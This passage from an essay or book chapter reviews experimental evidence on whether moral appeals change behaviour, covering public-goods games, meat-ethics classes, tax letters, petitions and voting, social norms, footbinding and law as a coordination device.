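In the Berkeley experiments, Binmore's prediction was right. Contributions fell before the message and fell again after it, and the golden rule had a lasting effect only when players could punish. His explanation, that people gradually learn what pays, is more controversial. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* supports it. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) argue instead, in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, that many people want to contribute, but slightly less than others do. If each person aims to give 80 per cent of what the others gave last time, contributions that start at 5 points will fall to 0.67 by the tenth round, even though nobody has learned anything about the game or become more selfish.

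Experienced players respond to moral messages, which the learning explanation does not easily account for. The Berkeley students had already played ten rounds, about as many as Binmore says people need to get close to equilibrium in a Prisoners' Dilemma, when the golden rule almost quadrupled their contributions. Binmore could say that they had learned that giving was a mistake, but that the message revived an old habit, which they then had to unlearn again. But the students may instead have stopped giving because others had, and been willing to try again once they had reason to think that others would.

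Fresh starts have a similar effect outside the laboratory. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* found that cooperation among borrowers in loan groups fell from round to round within each loan cycle, then jumped when a new cycle began, even if the group's members stayed the same. If people are still willing to cooperate after such a decline, a moral appeal can draw on that willingness again.

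Moral messages may have to be repeated. *Not just like starting over* found that after cooperation had failed, a message from a group's leader revived it more than a bare restart or expert advice did, and there was some evidence that repeating the message helped further. Dal Bó and Dal Bó suggest that people might attend mass every week partly because the effects of moral messages fade quickly. Their sessions lasted less than an hour on average, which is long enough to observe an appeal wearing off but too short to measure how years of sermons affect a person's preferences.

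## Moral appeals and conduct outside the laboratory

The Berkeley students played for a few cents a round and went home within about an hour. Other researchers have tested moral appeals on decisions people were already making, such as what to have for lunch, whether to pay a tax bill and how to vote. Coordination hardly matters for lunch, since a student can stop buying burgers whether or not her friends do. If an argument changes what she eats, Binmore can't easily explain the change as people settling on a different equilibrium.

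### Meat on campus

The primatologist Jane Goodall says she became a vegetarian after reading *Animal Liberation* by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer thinks philosophical arguments about meat often change what people eat, and Bradford Cokelet sided with him. Another philosopher, Eric Schwitzgebel, doubted that they have any detectable effect. The three ran an experiment together.

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. The meat group read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that people's enjoyment of meat can't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it in class for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute film with factory-farm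 footage at home. The charity group read and discussed an article by Singer on world poverty.

The researchers then matched 13,642 purchases at campus restaurants to 495 of the students. They analysed purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger, separately because these were more likely to be meals. Among these purchases, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Among all purchases, including drinks and snacks, the share fell from 28 to 25 per cent in the meat group and barely changed in the charity group.

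Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the test with 730 students. This time everyone studied meat ethics, and about half saw the film at the start of the discussion. The comparison group was 226 students who were not taking the courses.

| Group | Meat in all purchases, before and after | Meat in purchases of at least $4.99, before and after |
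|---|---|---|
| First study: meat ethics | 28.1%, 24.8% | 51.6%, 45.3% |
| First study: charity ethics | 27.9%, 28.7% | 51.6%, 51.9% |
| Replication: meat ethics with film | 29.6%, 20.9% | 51.4%, 36.7% |
| Replication: meat ethics without film | 29.8%, 25.1% | 50.0%, 46.8% |
| Replication: students not on the courses | 30.7%, 30.4% | 52.0%, 53.0% |

The students didn't know that anyone would look at their receipts, so they can't have been trying to please the researchers, as people in Capraro and colleagues' experiments may have been. But in the autumn courses of the first study, students were assigned to groups haphazardly, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also gave students a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant, and only a third used it. Of those who did, ten per cent in each group bought a meal without meat, but so few vouchers were used that the test could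 easily have missed a modest effect. In the replication, only 113 of the 730 students had usable receipts.

The small number of receipts makes it hard to tell what the film added. Students who saw it were no more likely than the others to call factory farming unethical or to promise to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. Their meat purchases fell further, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Among students who did not see the film, the fall was just statistically significant across all purchases and not significant for larger purchases.

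The effect in the first study lasted at least several weeks, with no sign of fading. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment at Occidental College that followed 215 economics students for an academic year. After a class on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet, the share of purchases containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, but it had returned to roughly its starting level by the end of the year.

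### What moved the students?

The natural explanation is a preference effect, since neither the price of a burger nor the consequences of buying one had changed. As defined here, a preference effect can include learning new facts about how farmers keep pigs, as long as the student's beliefs about other people stay the same. Hume would have recognised the case of someone who already dislikes cruelty and learns that her lunch involves it.

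But the students had also spent 50 minutes listening to each other, and may have concluded that avoiding meat was more common or more admired than they had supposed, which would be an expectation effect. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American after the first study that he suspected social influence had mattered most and rational argument least. His co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger part.

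The replication ruled out one version of the social explanation, that the effect depended on the teaching assistants being vegetarian. In the first study, all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some said so. In the replication, most of them ate meat, and their students cut meat from 28 to 23 per cent of all purchases, about as much as the vegetarians' students, who went from 30 to 23 per cent.

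Choosing lunch may not require coordination, but classmates could still have influenced each other. At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and the share who did ranged from 5 per cent in one class to 79 per cent in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

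Students' stated beliefs were a poor guide to what they bought. In the first study, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. But agreement was only weakly correlated (−0.13) with the share of a student's later purchases that contained meat. In the replication, students who agreed that it was unethical bought meat in 35 per cent of their larger purchases, compared with 50 per cent for the rest.

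Schwitzgebel and colleagues checked the receipts of students who had bought little meat after the class and found only one who seemed to have become vegetarian. Most of the drop in meat purchases came from many students buying meat slightly less often. The argument may have mattered mainly when a student was already undecided between a meat dish and a vegetarian one, such as a chicken quesadilla and a cheese one.

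### Why don't ethics professors behave better?

Schwitzgebel had expected no effect because his earlier research with Joshua Rust had found that ethics professors, whose work exposes them to moral arguments, behaved no better than other professors. The comparison included charitable giving, blood and organ donation, voting, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with one's mother and stealing library books. The ethicists were much more likely to say that eating meat is wrong, but they reported eating it about as often.

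This evidence isn't experimental, and people who choose to specialise in ethics may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Still, if a single class can reduce students' meat purchases, it is odd that decades of such arguments seem not to change how ethics professors behave.

Schwitzgebel suggests that professors take their cues from colleagues. Studying ethics changes what a professor thinks is right, but not what she sees other professors eating at the faculty lunch. A first-year student has less idea of what is normal, so a lively class can change her expectations as well as her opinions. If this is right, the students responded largely because their expectations changed, and the professors' behaviour shows that arguments have little effect when expectations stay the same.

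The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has proposed that ethics professors changed their behaviour as students and are now unlikely to change it further. But if so, they should still eat less meat than colleagues who never studied philosophy, unless the change wore off, as it did at Occidental.

### Letters to taxpayers

Moral appeals have a worse record of getting people to pay tax they could evade than of changing what students eat. A student who swaps a burger for a quesadilla gives up very little, while paying the tax costs money, as it did for the plumber with £1,000 to declare.

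In 1994 the Minnesota Department of Revenue sent letters with moral appeals to two large groups of taxpayers and no letter to a third. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001), in *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?*, compared how each group's reported income and tax paid changed from one year to the next. They found little evidence of an overall effect, although some kinds of taxpayer seemed to respond.

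De Neve, Imbert and colleagues (2021), in *How to Improve Tax Compliance?*, ran four experiments on the whole population of Belgian income taxpayers. Simpler letters raised compliance substantially, and warnings about enforcement raised it further. Appeals to tax morale, meaning people's non-financial reasons for paying, did not work and often backfired. Some of these messages described what taxes pay for, and others mentioned that most Belgians comply. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Different Messaging Strategies on Tax Compliance in Belgium*, the messages did not raise tax morale, so the result doesn't show that people ignore moral arguments they accept.

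The wider evidence is slightly more favourable. In *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, Antinyan and Asatryan (2024) combined randomised trials from many countries. Among taxpayers who received no letter, only about a quarter paid, filed or reported as they should, largely because many trials targeted people who were already late. A neutral reminder raised that share by 2.7 percentage points. Messages about tax morale raised it by 1.4 points more than a reminder did, and warnings about audits and fines raised it by 3.2 points more.

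In an earlier version based on 45 trials, Antinyan and Asatryan concluded that messages about tax morale were on average no better than neutral ones. The newer estimate may be too high, because they found signs that researchers were more likely to report positive and statistically significant results.

A reminder letter uses none of the three routes, since it only helps people who meant to pay and forgot. A warning works through incentives, although the fines and audits it describes already existed. The line "Nine out of ten people pay their taxes on time", used in one of the trials, was meant to change expectations. The claim that the village would suffer if people didn't pay their share was meant to change preferences. Antinyan and Asatryan found that none of the moral types mattered as much as warnings. Even the extra 1.4 points may not be wholly a moral effect, because any letter from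 a tax office also shows the recipient that the office knows where she lives.

Moral arguments may work when little is at stake and fail when money is involved, but the meat and tax experiments also differ in other ways. The students spent most of an hour on an argument and could raise objections, and their teachers gained nothing from persuading them. The taxpayers got a few sentences from the organisation that wanted their money. A fairer test of moral argument about tax would be more like the plumber's talk with her friend.

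### Changing minds and getting signatures

Political acts are less of a burden than paying taxes, but they also have less effect, because one signature or vote rarely changes the outcome. A slight wish to do the right thing could therefore be enough to decide whether someone acts.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14,779 British adults in two experiments. Each participant chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. In the control group, it discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

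The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also made people more willing to donate to the organisation behind the petition. In the first experiment, people donated £0.08 more of their bonus on average.

The researchers also asked participants how strongly they supported the petition before and after the chat, to check whether the approaches that raised support the most also produced the most signatures. They found no statistically significant correlation between the two effects, either across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment (0.05) or across the eight persuasion strategies in the second (0.18). Giving people facts about the issue raised support the most and signing the least, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy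 for getting signatures, which let the model mix all the techniques, raised signing by 23.7 points.

These correlations compare strategies rather than individuals. All eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, which left little variation for opinion change to predict, and an analysis of eight or 15 data points could easily miss a moderate relationship. But opinions changed mostly among people who had not previously supported the petition, whereas most signatures came from people who had.

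Alger and Weibull's threshold, described earlier, suggests how this could happen. An opponent may become noticeably more sympathetic and still be far from signing, like the player whose κ rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A supporter who had never got round to signing needs only a small push to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly distinguish persuading people from mobilising them.

This looks like a preference effect in the sense used here, since the chats offered no reward for signing. But it needn't involve new values, and much of what the models did was not moral argument. One strategy used empathy and outrage at injustice, but others had people plan when and how they would act, or led them through a series of small commitments. Some people may have signed because it felt awkward to refuse after a friendly conversation. The researchers also paid participants, and it would be harder to get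 seven minutes of a stranger's attention in an ordinary campaign.

### A party's emails and a vote about cows

*Fostering Costly Political Engagement with Moralized Messages*, by the political scientist Francisco Tomas-Valiente Jorda, directly compared moral and non-moral appeals among 19,656 subscribers to an Austrian party's newsletter. One group received extra emails that appealed to values such as freedom, fairness and inclusion. Another received extra emails that defended the party's position on similar issues by appealing to efficiency, cost and feasibility. Both sets of emails criticised populist politicians and asked for money and help. A third group received no extra emails.

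The moral emails tripled an index of activism compared with the third group. Nearly all of the increase came from donations. The practical emails had no detectable effect, although people opened them about as often as the moral ones. So the difference probably came from what people read after opening the emails.

This is some of the best evidence in favour of moral language, because it measures donations using the party's own records. People presumably read the emails alone, and nobody rewarded or punished them for giving, so a preference effect seems likely. An expectation effect is also possible if the moral emails made readers think that other supporters would give. Like the chats about petitions, the emails moved people who were mostly sympathetic already, in this case subscribers to the party's newsletter. Tripling an index also needn't mean many more donors if few people give in response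 to a newsletter anyway.

A Swiss experiment tested an appeal to voters' self-image. In November 2018 the Swiss voted on whether to subsidise farmers who let their cows and goats keep their horns. Opponents argued that farmers might then tie the animals up, which could be just as cruel. Before the ballot, Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues (2024), in *Self-signaling in voting*, told some voters about research showing that "good-hearted people tend to be good to animals", without making any argument about horns or subsidies.

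After the ballot, 40.0 per cent of people who had seen the message said they had voted Yes, compared with 36.4 per cent of those who had seen no message. After adjusting for participants' earlier views and other differences, the researchers estimated the effect at 6.8 percentage points. People who had seen the message were just as willing to read arguments against the proposal but found the arguments in favour more convincing. Mechtenberg and colleagues think people wanted to see themselves as good-hearted and therefore wanted to believe that a Yes vote would help animals.

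That would be a preference effect, since voting Yes had become a better way to feel good about oneself. The researchers told some participants that they would later discuss the vote with a stranger online, which had no detectable effect on their votes. Social approval therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although people may already have been discussing the vote with friends. The votes were self-reported, and some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

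The experiment gives some reason to doubt that moral argument improves political decisions. The message made people less critical of one side's case without giving them any reason to think it was true. In a large election, a voter can engage in this kind of wishful thinking with almost no harm to herself.

### When the neighbours will know who voted

The best-known test of moral appeals on turnout also shows how much more likely people are to vote when others will know whether they did. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer describe sending letters to tens of thousands of households before Michigan's August 2006 primary. One letter only urged people to do their civic duty and vote. Another also listed which members of the household and which neighbours had voted in recent elections, and promised an updated list after the primary.

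Turnout was 29.7 per cent among people who received no letter. The civic duty letter, which made only the moral appeal, raised it by 1.8 points, to 31.5 per cent. The letter that added a list, so that people's neighbours would find out whether they had voted, raised it by 8.1 points, to 37.8 per cent. A third letter, which showed people only their own household's voting record, raised it by 4.9 points.

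The civic duty letter could have worked through preferences, or simply as a reminder. Most of the larger effect looks like an incentive effect, because voting now protected people from their neighbours' disapproval. But the list would have had little effect in a place where nobody thought of voting as a duty. The letter with the list made it harder to break an accepted moral rule unnoticed, which is what moral talk should do under the maintenance reading.

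Later experiments found the same kind of effect, but it was often much smaller. When Gerber and other colleagues studied nearly two million people in 17 American states in 2014, a letter showing people their own voting record raised turnout by only 0.7 percentage points. Those elections were more prominent than the Michigan primary, so many of the people who could be persuaded to vote were probably going to vote anyway.

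Social pressure can also raise turnout without a list. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite research by Stefano DellaVigna and others showing that turnout is higher when people expect someone to ask them whether they voted. A person who dislikes lying can avoid an awkward answer by voting.

### Arguing from the other side's values

If most appeals mobilise people who already agree, campaigners need another way to reach those who don't. Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from values the audience holds, even if the campaigner's own side usually argues from different ones. Bono did this when he used Leviticus with Jesse Helms. American liberals tend to emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity.

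Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer applied this to the environment in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). When they described pollution as contamination of something pure, instead of as harm, most of the gap between conservatives' and liberals' environmental attitudes disappeared. This is good evidence that reframing can change what people tell researchers, but given the results of the petition experiments, it would be rash to assume that it changes their behaviour as much.

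A small British experiment on climate change came closer to measuring conduct. In *Mobilizing Climate Action with Moral Appeals*, Spaiser and Nisbett (2025) had 156 people record their daily activities in a phone app for eight weeks. Some saw a new moral appeal each day, based on care or fairness, such as a message about what people owe their grandchildren. This group reported lower carbon emissions than the others, especially from heating, and more civic and political action on climate. The increase in political action extended to people who leaned to the centre or the right.

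So an appeal to care and fairness can sometimes reach people outside the group that uses those values most. But the messages did not work on everyone, and they may have increased emissions from food and car journeys among people with egoistic values. A preference effect could explain both responses if the appeals strengthened some people's concern and irritated others. All the figures are self-reported, though, and people who read a daily message about their duty to the climate may underreport how much they drive or eat meat.

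### How well do moral appeals work on average?

Single experiments can mislead, especially when researchers selectively publish the successful ones. Two recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find that moral appeals change behaviour slightly.

The University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026) describes research by Sylvia Xu and four colleagues on areas such as the environment, vaccination and compliance with public rules. They found that moral appeals had a small positive effect on average. Appeals worked better when they mentioned that other people already behave well, which points to an expectation effect. They also worked better when they stressed what is wrong with failing to act than when they praised doing the right thing. That could be a preference effect, if people feel worse about doing harm than about missing a chance to do good.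 Pushy language made appeals less effective, perhaps because people dislike being told what to do.

In *Forced to Face the Truth*, Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues (2026) estimate that moral reminders improve behaviour by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an average person who has seen a reminder behaves better than about 59 per cent of those who haven't, instead of 50 per cent. Information about the consequences of an act, which is closest to what the Riverside students got from Rachels, worked particularly well. This fits a preference effect.

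Xu and her colleagues found no condition in which moral appeals had a negative effect, while Frohly and colleagues found significant backfiring in 12 per cent of studies. Both findings can be right, because an appeal that helps on average can still do harm in particular places, as the Belgian letters often did. Frohly and colleagues also found that backfiring was more likely when the reminder told people what others approve of. So a campaigner using social norms may do better to say that most people recycle than that most people think everyone should.

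These averages may also overstate what governments can achieve. Antinyan and Asatryan cite Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who compared trials of all kinds of nudges, not only moral ones. The average effect in trials run by government nudge units was 1.4 percentage points, about a sixth of the average in trials that academics had published. Much of the difference arose because academics' unsuccessful trials went unpublished.

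## Social norms: how public argument changes expectations

A mother who hates footbinding may bind her daughter's feet anyway, because she expects no respectable family to accept a bride with natural feet. She needs to know that other families also oppose the practice and are about to give it up. Another sermon against it won't help her, because she already agrees that it's wrong.

### What makes a rule a social norm

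In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a social norm by the preferences and beliefs of the people who live under it. They know the rule and the situations it covers, and they prefer to follow it if they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people think they ought to follow it, and perhaps will punish them if they don't. People differ in how many others count as enough and in why they comply. Some fear punishment, some want to please, and some think that what others expect of them is reasonable.

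On this definition, a norm can exist even when hardly anyone is seen to follow it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers in East Africa, mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay. They would have had no reason to do this unless they felt bound by a norm of returning favours.

Habits, conventions and moral rules don't depend on both kinds of expectation.

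| Kind of rule | Example | Would a person drop it if others did? | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit or custom | Using an umbrella in the rain | No, because it meets a need | A better way to meet the need, or news of its hidden costs |
| Convention | Driving on the left | Yes | A believable announcement that everyone is switching |
| Social norm | Returning favours | Yes, or if others no longer expected it of her | New beliefs about what others do and approve of |
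| Moral rule | Not killing | No, at least in principle | A change in her own convictions |

The same practice can be a social norm for one group and closer to a moral rule for another. In the later *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri imagines two groups that marry off their daughters at puberty. Both worry about the family's honour, but only one believes that its religion requires early marriage. Building safe schools and paying parents to use them might change the practice in the group without that belief, but it would be much harder to change in the religious group.

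A moral argument addresses the listener's own view of what is right. Changing that view is enough to change her behaviour if she follows a rule out of conviction, but if she follows it because of what others expect, she may accept the argument and still follow the rule. Bicchieri cites research showing that general attitudes are at best weakly correlated with behaviour, and thinks that people's beliefs about what others approve of matter more. To change a social norm, an argument must also change those beliefs, in many people at about the same time.

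An argument can also lead people to apply a norm they already hold. Bicchieri thinks people often follow norms automatically, after classifying a new situation as similar to ones they remember. Posters on Italian beaches ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea, while Swedish appeals refer to "our" environment, presumably because each wording brings a different norm to mind. In *Revising Rules, Shifting Schemas*, Bruner and Muldoon think more work is needed on how these classifications relate to the rules people follow before the theory can be used to predict which campaigns will succeed.

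### How a norm changes the Prisoners' Dilemma

Someone who follows a norm of cooperation doesn't want to be exploited, but she doesn't want to exploit a cooperative partner either. In Binmore's Prisoners' Dilemma, suppose that playing hawk against a dove costs her g in guilt or disapproval. If she puts probability p on her partner playing dove, then dove is worth 2p to her and hawk is worth (3 − g)p + (1 − p). Dove is her best reply when

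p ≥ 1/g.

If g is 2, she cooperates when she is at least 50 per cent confident that her partner will. If g is 2.5, she needs only 40 per cent. If g is below 1, she won't cooperate however confident she is.

A norm turns a Prisoners' Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt by attaching guilt, g, to playing hawk. For a pure norm follower, g depends on normative expectations. If she thinks nobody expects her to cooperate, she feels no guilt, and the original dilemma returns.

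A woman with a g of 2 who is 45 per cent confident in her partner will play hawk. A campaigner could change that by making her feel worse about cheating, which would raise g, or by giving her better reason to trust her partner, which would raise p.

### Why believe a promise to cooperate?

In the Stag Hunt, Adam can't raise Eve's confidence just by promising to cooperate, because he would want her to cooperate whatever he planned to do himself. Binmore therefore advises reformers to create more situations in which people have good reason to be honest.

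Talk works better in experiments than this argument suggests. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) had people play a version of the Stag Hunt. Without communication, they almost never reached the better equilibrium. They reached it about half the time when one player could announce a plan, and about nine times in ten when both could. But a player who made the safe choice in that game earned the same whatever the partner did, and so had nothing to gain by lying about it. Gary Charness (2000) used payoffs that reward lying, as Binmore's do. Messages still helped a great deal when the sender wrote them before choosing a move, but much less when the sender chose first.

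Promises also increase cooperation in games where each player would gain by cheating. *Norms and Beliefs* (Bicchieri and Mercier, 2014) describes public goods games in which contributions can stay very high round after round if players are allowed to talk. Some of the effect comes from contact alone, since even looking each other in the eye makes people more cooperative, but most comes from the chance to make promises, which the majority keep.

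One explanation is that most people dislike breaking their word, or being known to have broken it. Suppose that lying about his plans lowers Adam's payoff by c. In the Stag Hunt, if he promises dove, plays hawk and is believed, he gets 3 − c, whereas if he keeps quiet he can get 2 from mutual hawk. If c is more than 1, he does worse by lying, so Eve has reason to believe him. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, anyone who has promised dove does better by playing it if c is more than 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ullmann-Margalit thought that her two soldiers needed a moral norm of this kind, which would make them keep their promises and punish those who don't.

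Adam could also make a sacrifice that wouldn't be worthwhile for a liar. Mutual dove gives an honest Adam 2 more than mutual hawk, but deceiving Eve gives a dishonest Adam only 1 more. If he first gives up 1.5, he ends up with 2.5 if he is honest and 1.5 if he is dishonest, compared with 2 from mutual hawk. Eve can therefore treat the sacrifice as evidence that he is honest. Similarly, a reformer who leaves his own daughter's feet unbound, at some risk to her prospects, is more believable than one who only gives speeches.

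Bicchieri and Mercier point out that laboratory promises face fewer obstacles than most political ones, because players don't have to overcome an existing norm against cooperating. In some societies, people punish those who contribute generously, apparently because generosity puts pressure on everyone else. Similarly, a family that promises not to cut its daughters may suffer for keeping the promise, and both the family and those who hear the promise know this.

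### What everyone knows that everyone knows

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe explains why a public statement can succeed where many private ones fail. In his example, two colleagues are on a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. If they can't see each other, both may hear the shout but stay on, because neither knows whether the other heard. It still isn't enough for one to see the other look up, because the one who looked up may not know she was seen. If their eyes meet, each knows that the other heard and that the other knows this too, so they get off.

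Chwe argues that ceremonies, rallies and popular broadcasts do the same for large groups. A person in the crowd hears the message and sees everyone else hearing it. Governments that fear protest therefore try to prevent public events. When Egypt's president Anwar Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, major riots broke out. Later governments made the loaves smaller and mixed in cheaper corn flour. Each customer might notice the change, but couldn't tell how many others had noticed.

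A public call doesn't have to appeal to everyone in the same way. Chwe describes a protest with militants who will march with a few others, moderates who want a respectable number, and hangers-on who don't care about the cause but like big crowds. The only requirement is that none of them becomes less willing to come as others join. If people would rather stay home while others march, common knowledge alone won't bring them out. But it may help them agree to shun those who stay home, because most people will join a punishment only if others do.

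A field experiment in Mexico supports this view of publicity. Kumar's *How Media Influence Social Norms* describes an hour-long audio soap opera about violence against women that the researcher Eric Arias and a local organisation produced for a small town in Oaxaca. Some people received it on a CD to hear alone, some heard it together at a meeting, and some heard it over the village loudspeaker. Hearing it publicly made people less accepting of violence and made them think their neighbours were less accepting too, while hearing it alone had no clear effect. Much of the evidence comes from surveys, but the soap opera was the same in every case, so a better argument can't explain the difference. Similarly, in the Berkeley experiments, the golden rule raised contributions most when players knew that everyone had read it.

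### Hidden opinion and sudden change

People can be badly wrong about what others think. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 per cent believed that most whites in their area did. In the early 1970s, all the Oregon landlords who were asked said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would.

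The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for what people do when social pressure leads them to express views in public that they don't hold. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that it can keep an unpopular regime or custom going for decades. Each opponent who keeps quiet makes the opposition look smaller, which gives others a reason to keep quiet too. If a few people speak out, others may follow, and support that had looked solid can vanish in weeks. Kuran thinks this is why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including those who took part. In a survey a few months after the fall of the Berlin Wall, 76 per cent of East Germans said it had taken them completely by surprise.

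The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how a small initial difference can decide whether a protest spreads. A crowd of 100 people might have thresholds running from 0 to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before she will join. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would protest alone.

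The two crowds have average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51, so a pollster could hardly tell them apart. But a campaigner who persuades any one of the 99 bystanders in the second crowd to join a lone protester will bring out all 100 people. If she instead lowers every bystander's threshold to 2, only one person will protest, even though she has changed far more minds.

She could also try to fill the square without changing anyone's threshold. Everyone protesting is an equilibrium in the second crowd too, because each person would then have 99 others with them, enough for even the most cautious. A public call to meet at noon could therefore work if people believed the others would answer it.

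Granovetter's model is better at explaining surprises than at predicting them. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so a theorist can always find a set that fits what happened. Surveys taken after a revolution don't reliably show what the thresholds were, because people may exaggerate how much they had opposed the old regime. A more convincing test is to measure hidden opinion first, reveal it, and see what people do.

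### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a study of 500 young married men in Riyadh. At the time, a Saudi woman who wanted a job outside the home usually needed her husband's support. The researchers brought the men together in groups from the same neighbourhood and asked each man privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Nearly nine in ten said yes, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in their group had agreed.

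The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man could choose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. A few months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives, and 6 per cent had been interviewed for one, compared with 1 per cent. The informed men's wives were also slightly more likely to have a job outside the home, but that difference could be due to chance.

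These men learned a fact about their neighbours, not a reason why women should work, and some of them then acted on a view they already held. This is strong evidence for an expectation effect. In a related experiment, women who learned how many men approved were more likely to switch from a job they could do at home to a better-paid one outside it.

The men's approval may have had limits, though. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of students at King Saud University in which people also underestimated support for women's work. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. A man can think women should be allowed to work and still worry about what will happen at home if his own wife does.

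### The end of footbinding

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, then most stopped within a few decades. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that they had been caught in a bad convention. Parents bound their daughters' feet so that they could marry well. As long as everyone else did it, a family that stopped alone would ruin its daughter's prospects, even if every family would have preferred to stop together.

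From the late nineteenth century, reformers told people that the rest of the world didn't bind feet and explained the advantages of natural feet. They also formed associations whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Mackie thinks the pledge was crucial, because it provided husbands for the girls whose parents kept it. An association needed only enough families to marry into each other, even if they were a minority. In Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and practically zero in 1919.

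The speed of the change fits Mackie's account, but Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer a competing explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). Drawing on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women, they argue that footbinding kept young girls sitting at home spinning and weaving. When factory-made cloth destroyed the value of that work, parents had less reason to bind their daughters' feet. If they are right, pledges may have spread most easily where the practice was already losing its purpose.

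Mackie predicted that the same method would work against female genital cutting. In 1997, women in the Senegalese village of Malicounda Bambara publicly gave up the practice after taking classes run by the organisation Tostan. An imam from another village pointed out that families couldn't stop alone, because their relatives and future in-laws lived elsewhere. He walked from village to village, and the following year thirteen communities jointly declared that they would stop.

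But cutting doesn't always depend on coordination. Charles Efferson and colleagues (2015) studied 45 communities in Sudan and found cut and uncut girls living side by side in most of them, at widely varying rates. They had expected nearly everyone to cut their daughters in some communities and hardly anyone to do so in others. Families there seem to have decided for themselves, or to have been influenced by groups much smaller than the village. An argument that persuaded each family would be more useful to them than a mass pledge.

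### Law as a focal point

Governments can reach an especially wide audience. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, and the change went smoothly because nobody wanted to be on the left once everyone else had moved. The law professor Richard McAdams argues that many laws work partly this way. A give-way sign works when no police officer is watching because each driver expects the other to follow it. A ban on smoking in restaurants can succeed with few fines if non-smokers start to complain because they expect smokers to back down, and smokers back down because they expect complaints.

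McAdams and Janice Nadler (2005) tested the idea with a laboratory game in which each player wanted the other to yield, but both did worst if neither yielded. A message that singled out one outcome made people more likely to play their part in it, even if a spinner had picked that outcome at random. Binmore, who treats laws as written conventions, could easily accept this result.

The political scientist Barry Weingast extended the argument to constitutions in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). A ruler can rob one group of citizens if the others stand by, but loses power if all the groups resist together. Suppose a group loses 1 by helping another resist, but if it refuses, the ruler will take 3 from it in every later round. It should help if 3δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which is true whenever δ is at least 1/4. So even fairly impatient citizens can keep a ruler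 in check, but only if they agree on when to act. They may disagree about which taxes or arrests are abuses, and a ruler can exploit that by favouring some of them. A written constitution helps by setting limits that everyone can see the ruler break. Moral argument about rights can help to set those limits, if it produces agreement and not just strong feelings on each side.

Law can also fail as a signal. Montaigne complained that when French laws reserved velvet and gold lace for princes, they only made everyone else want to wear them. Commoners wanted to imitate the nobility, not coordinate with it, and they learned from the law what to imitate.

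### Does policy change conduct more than argument does?

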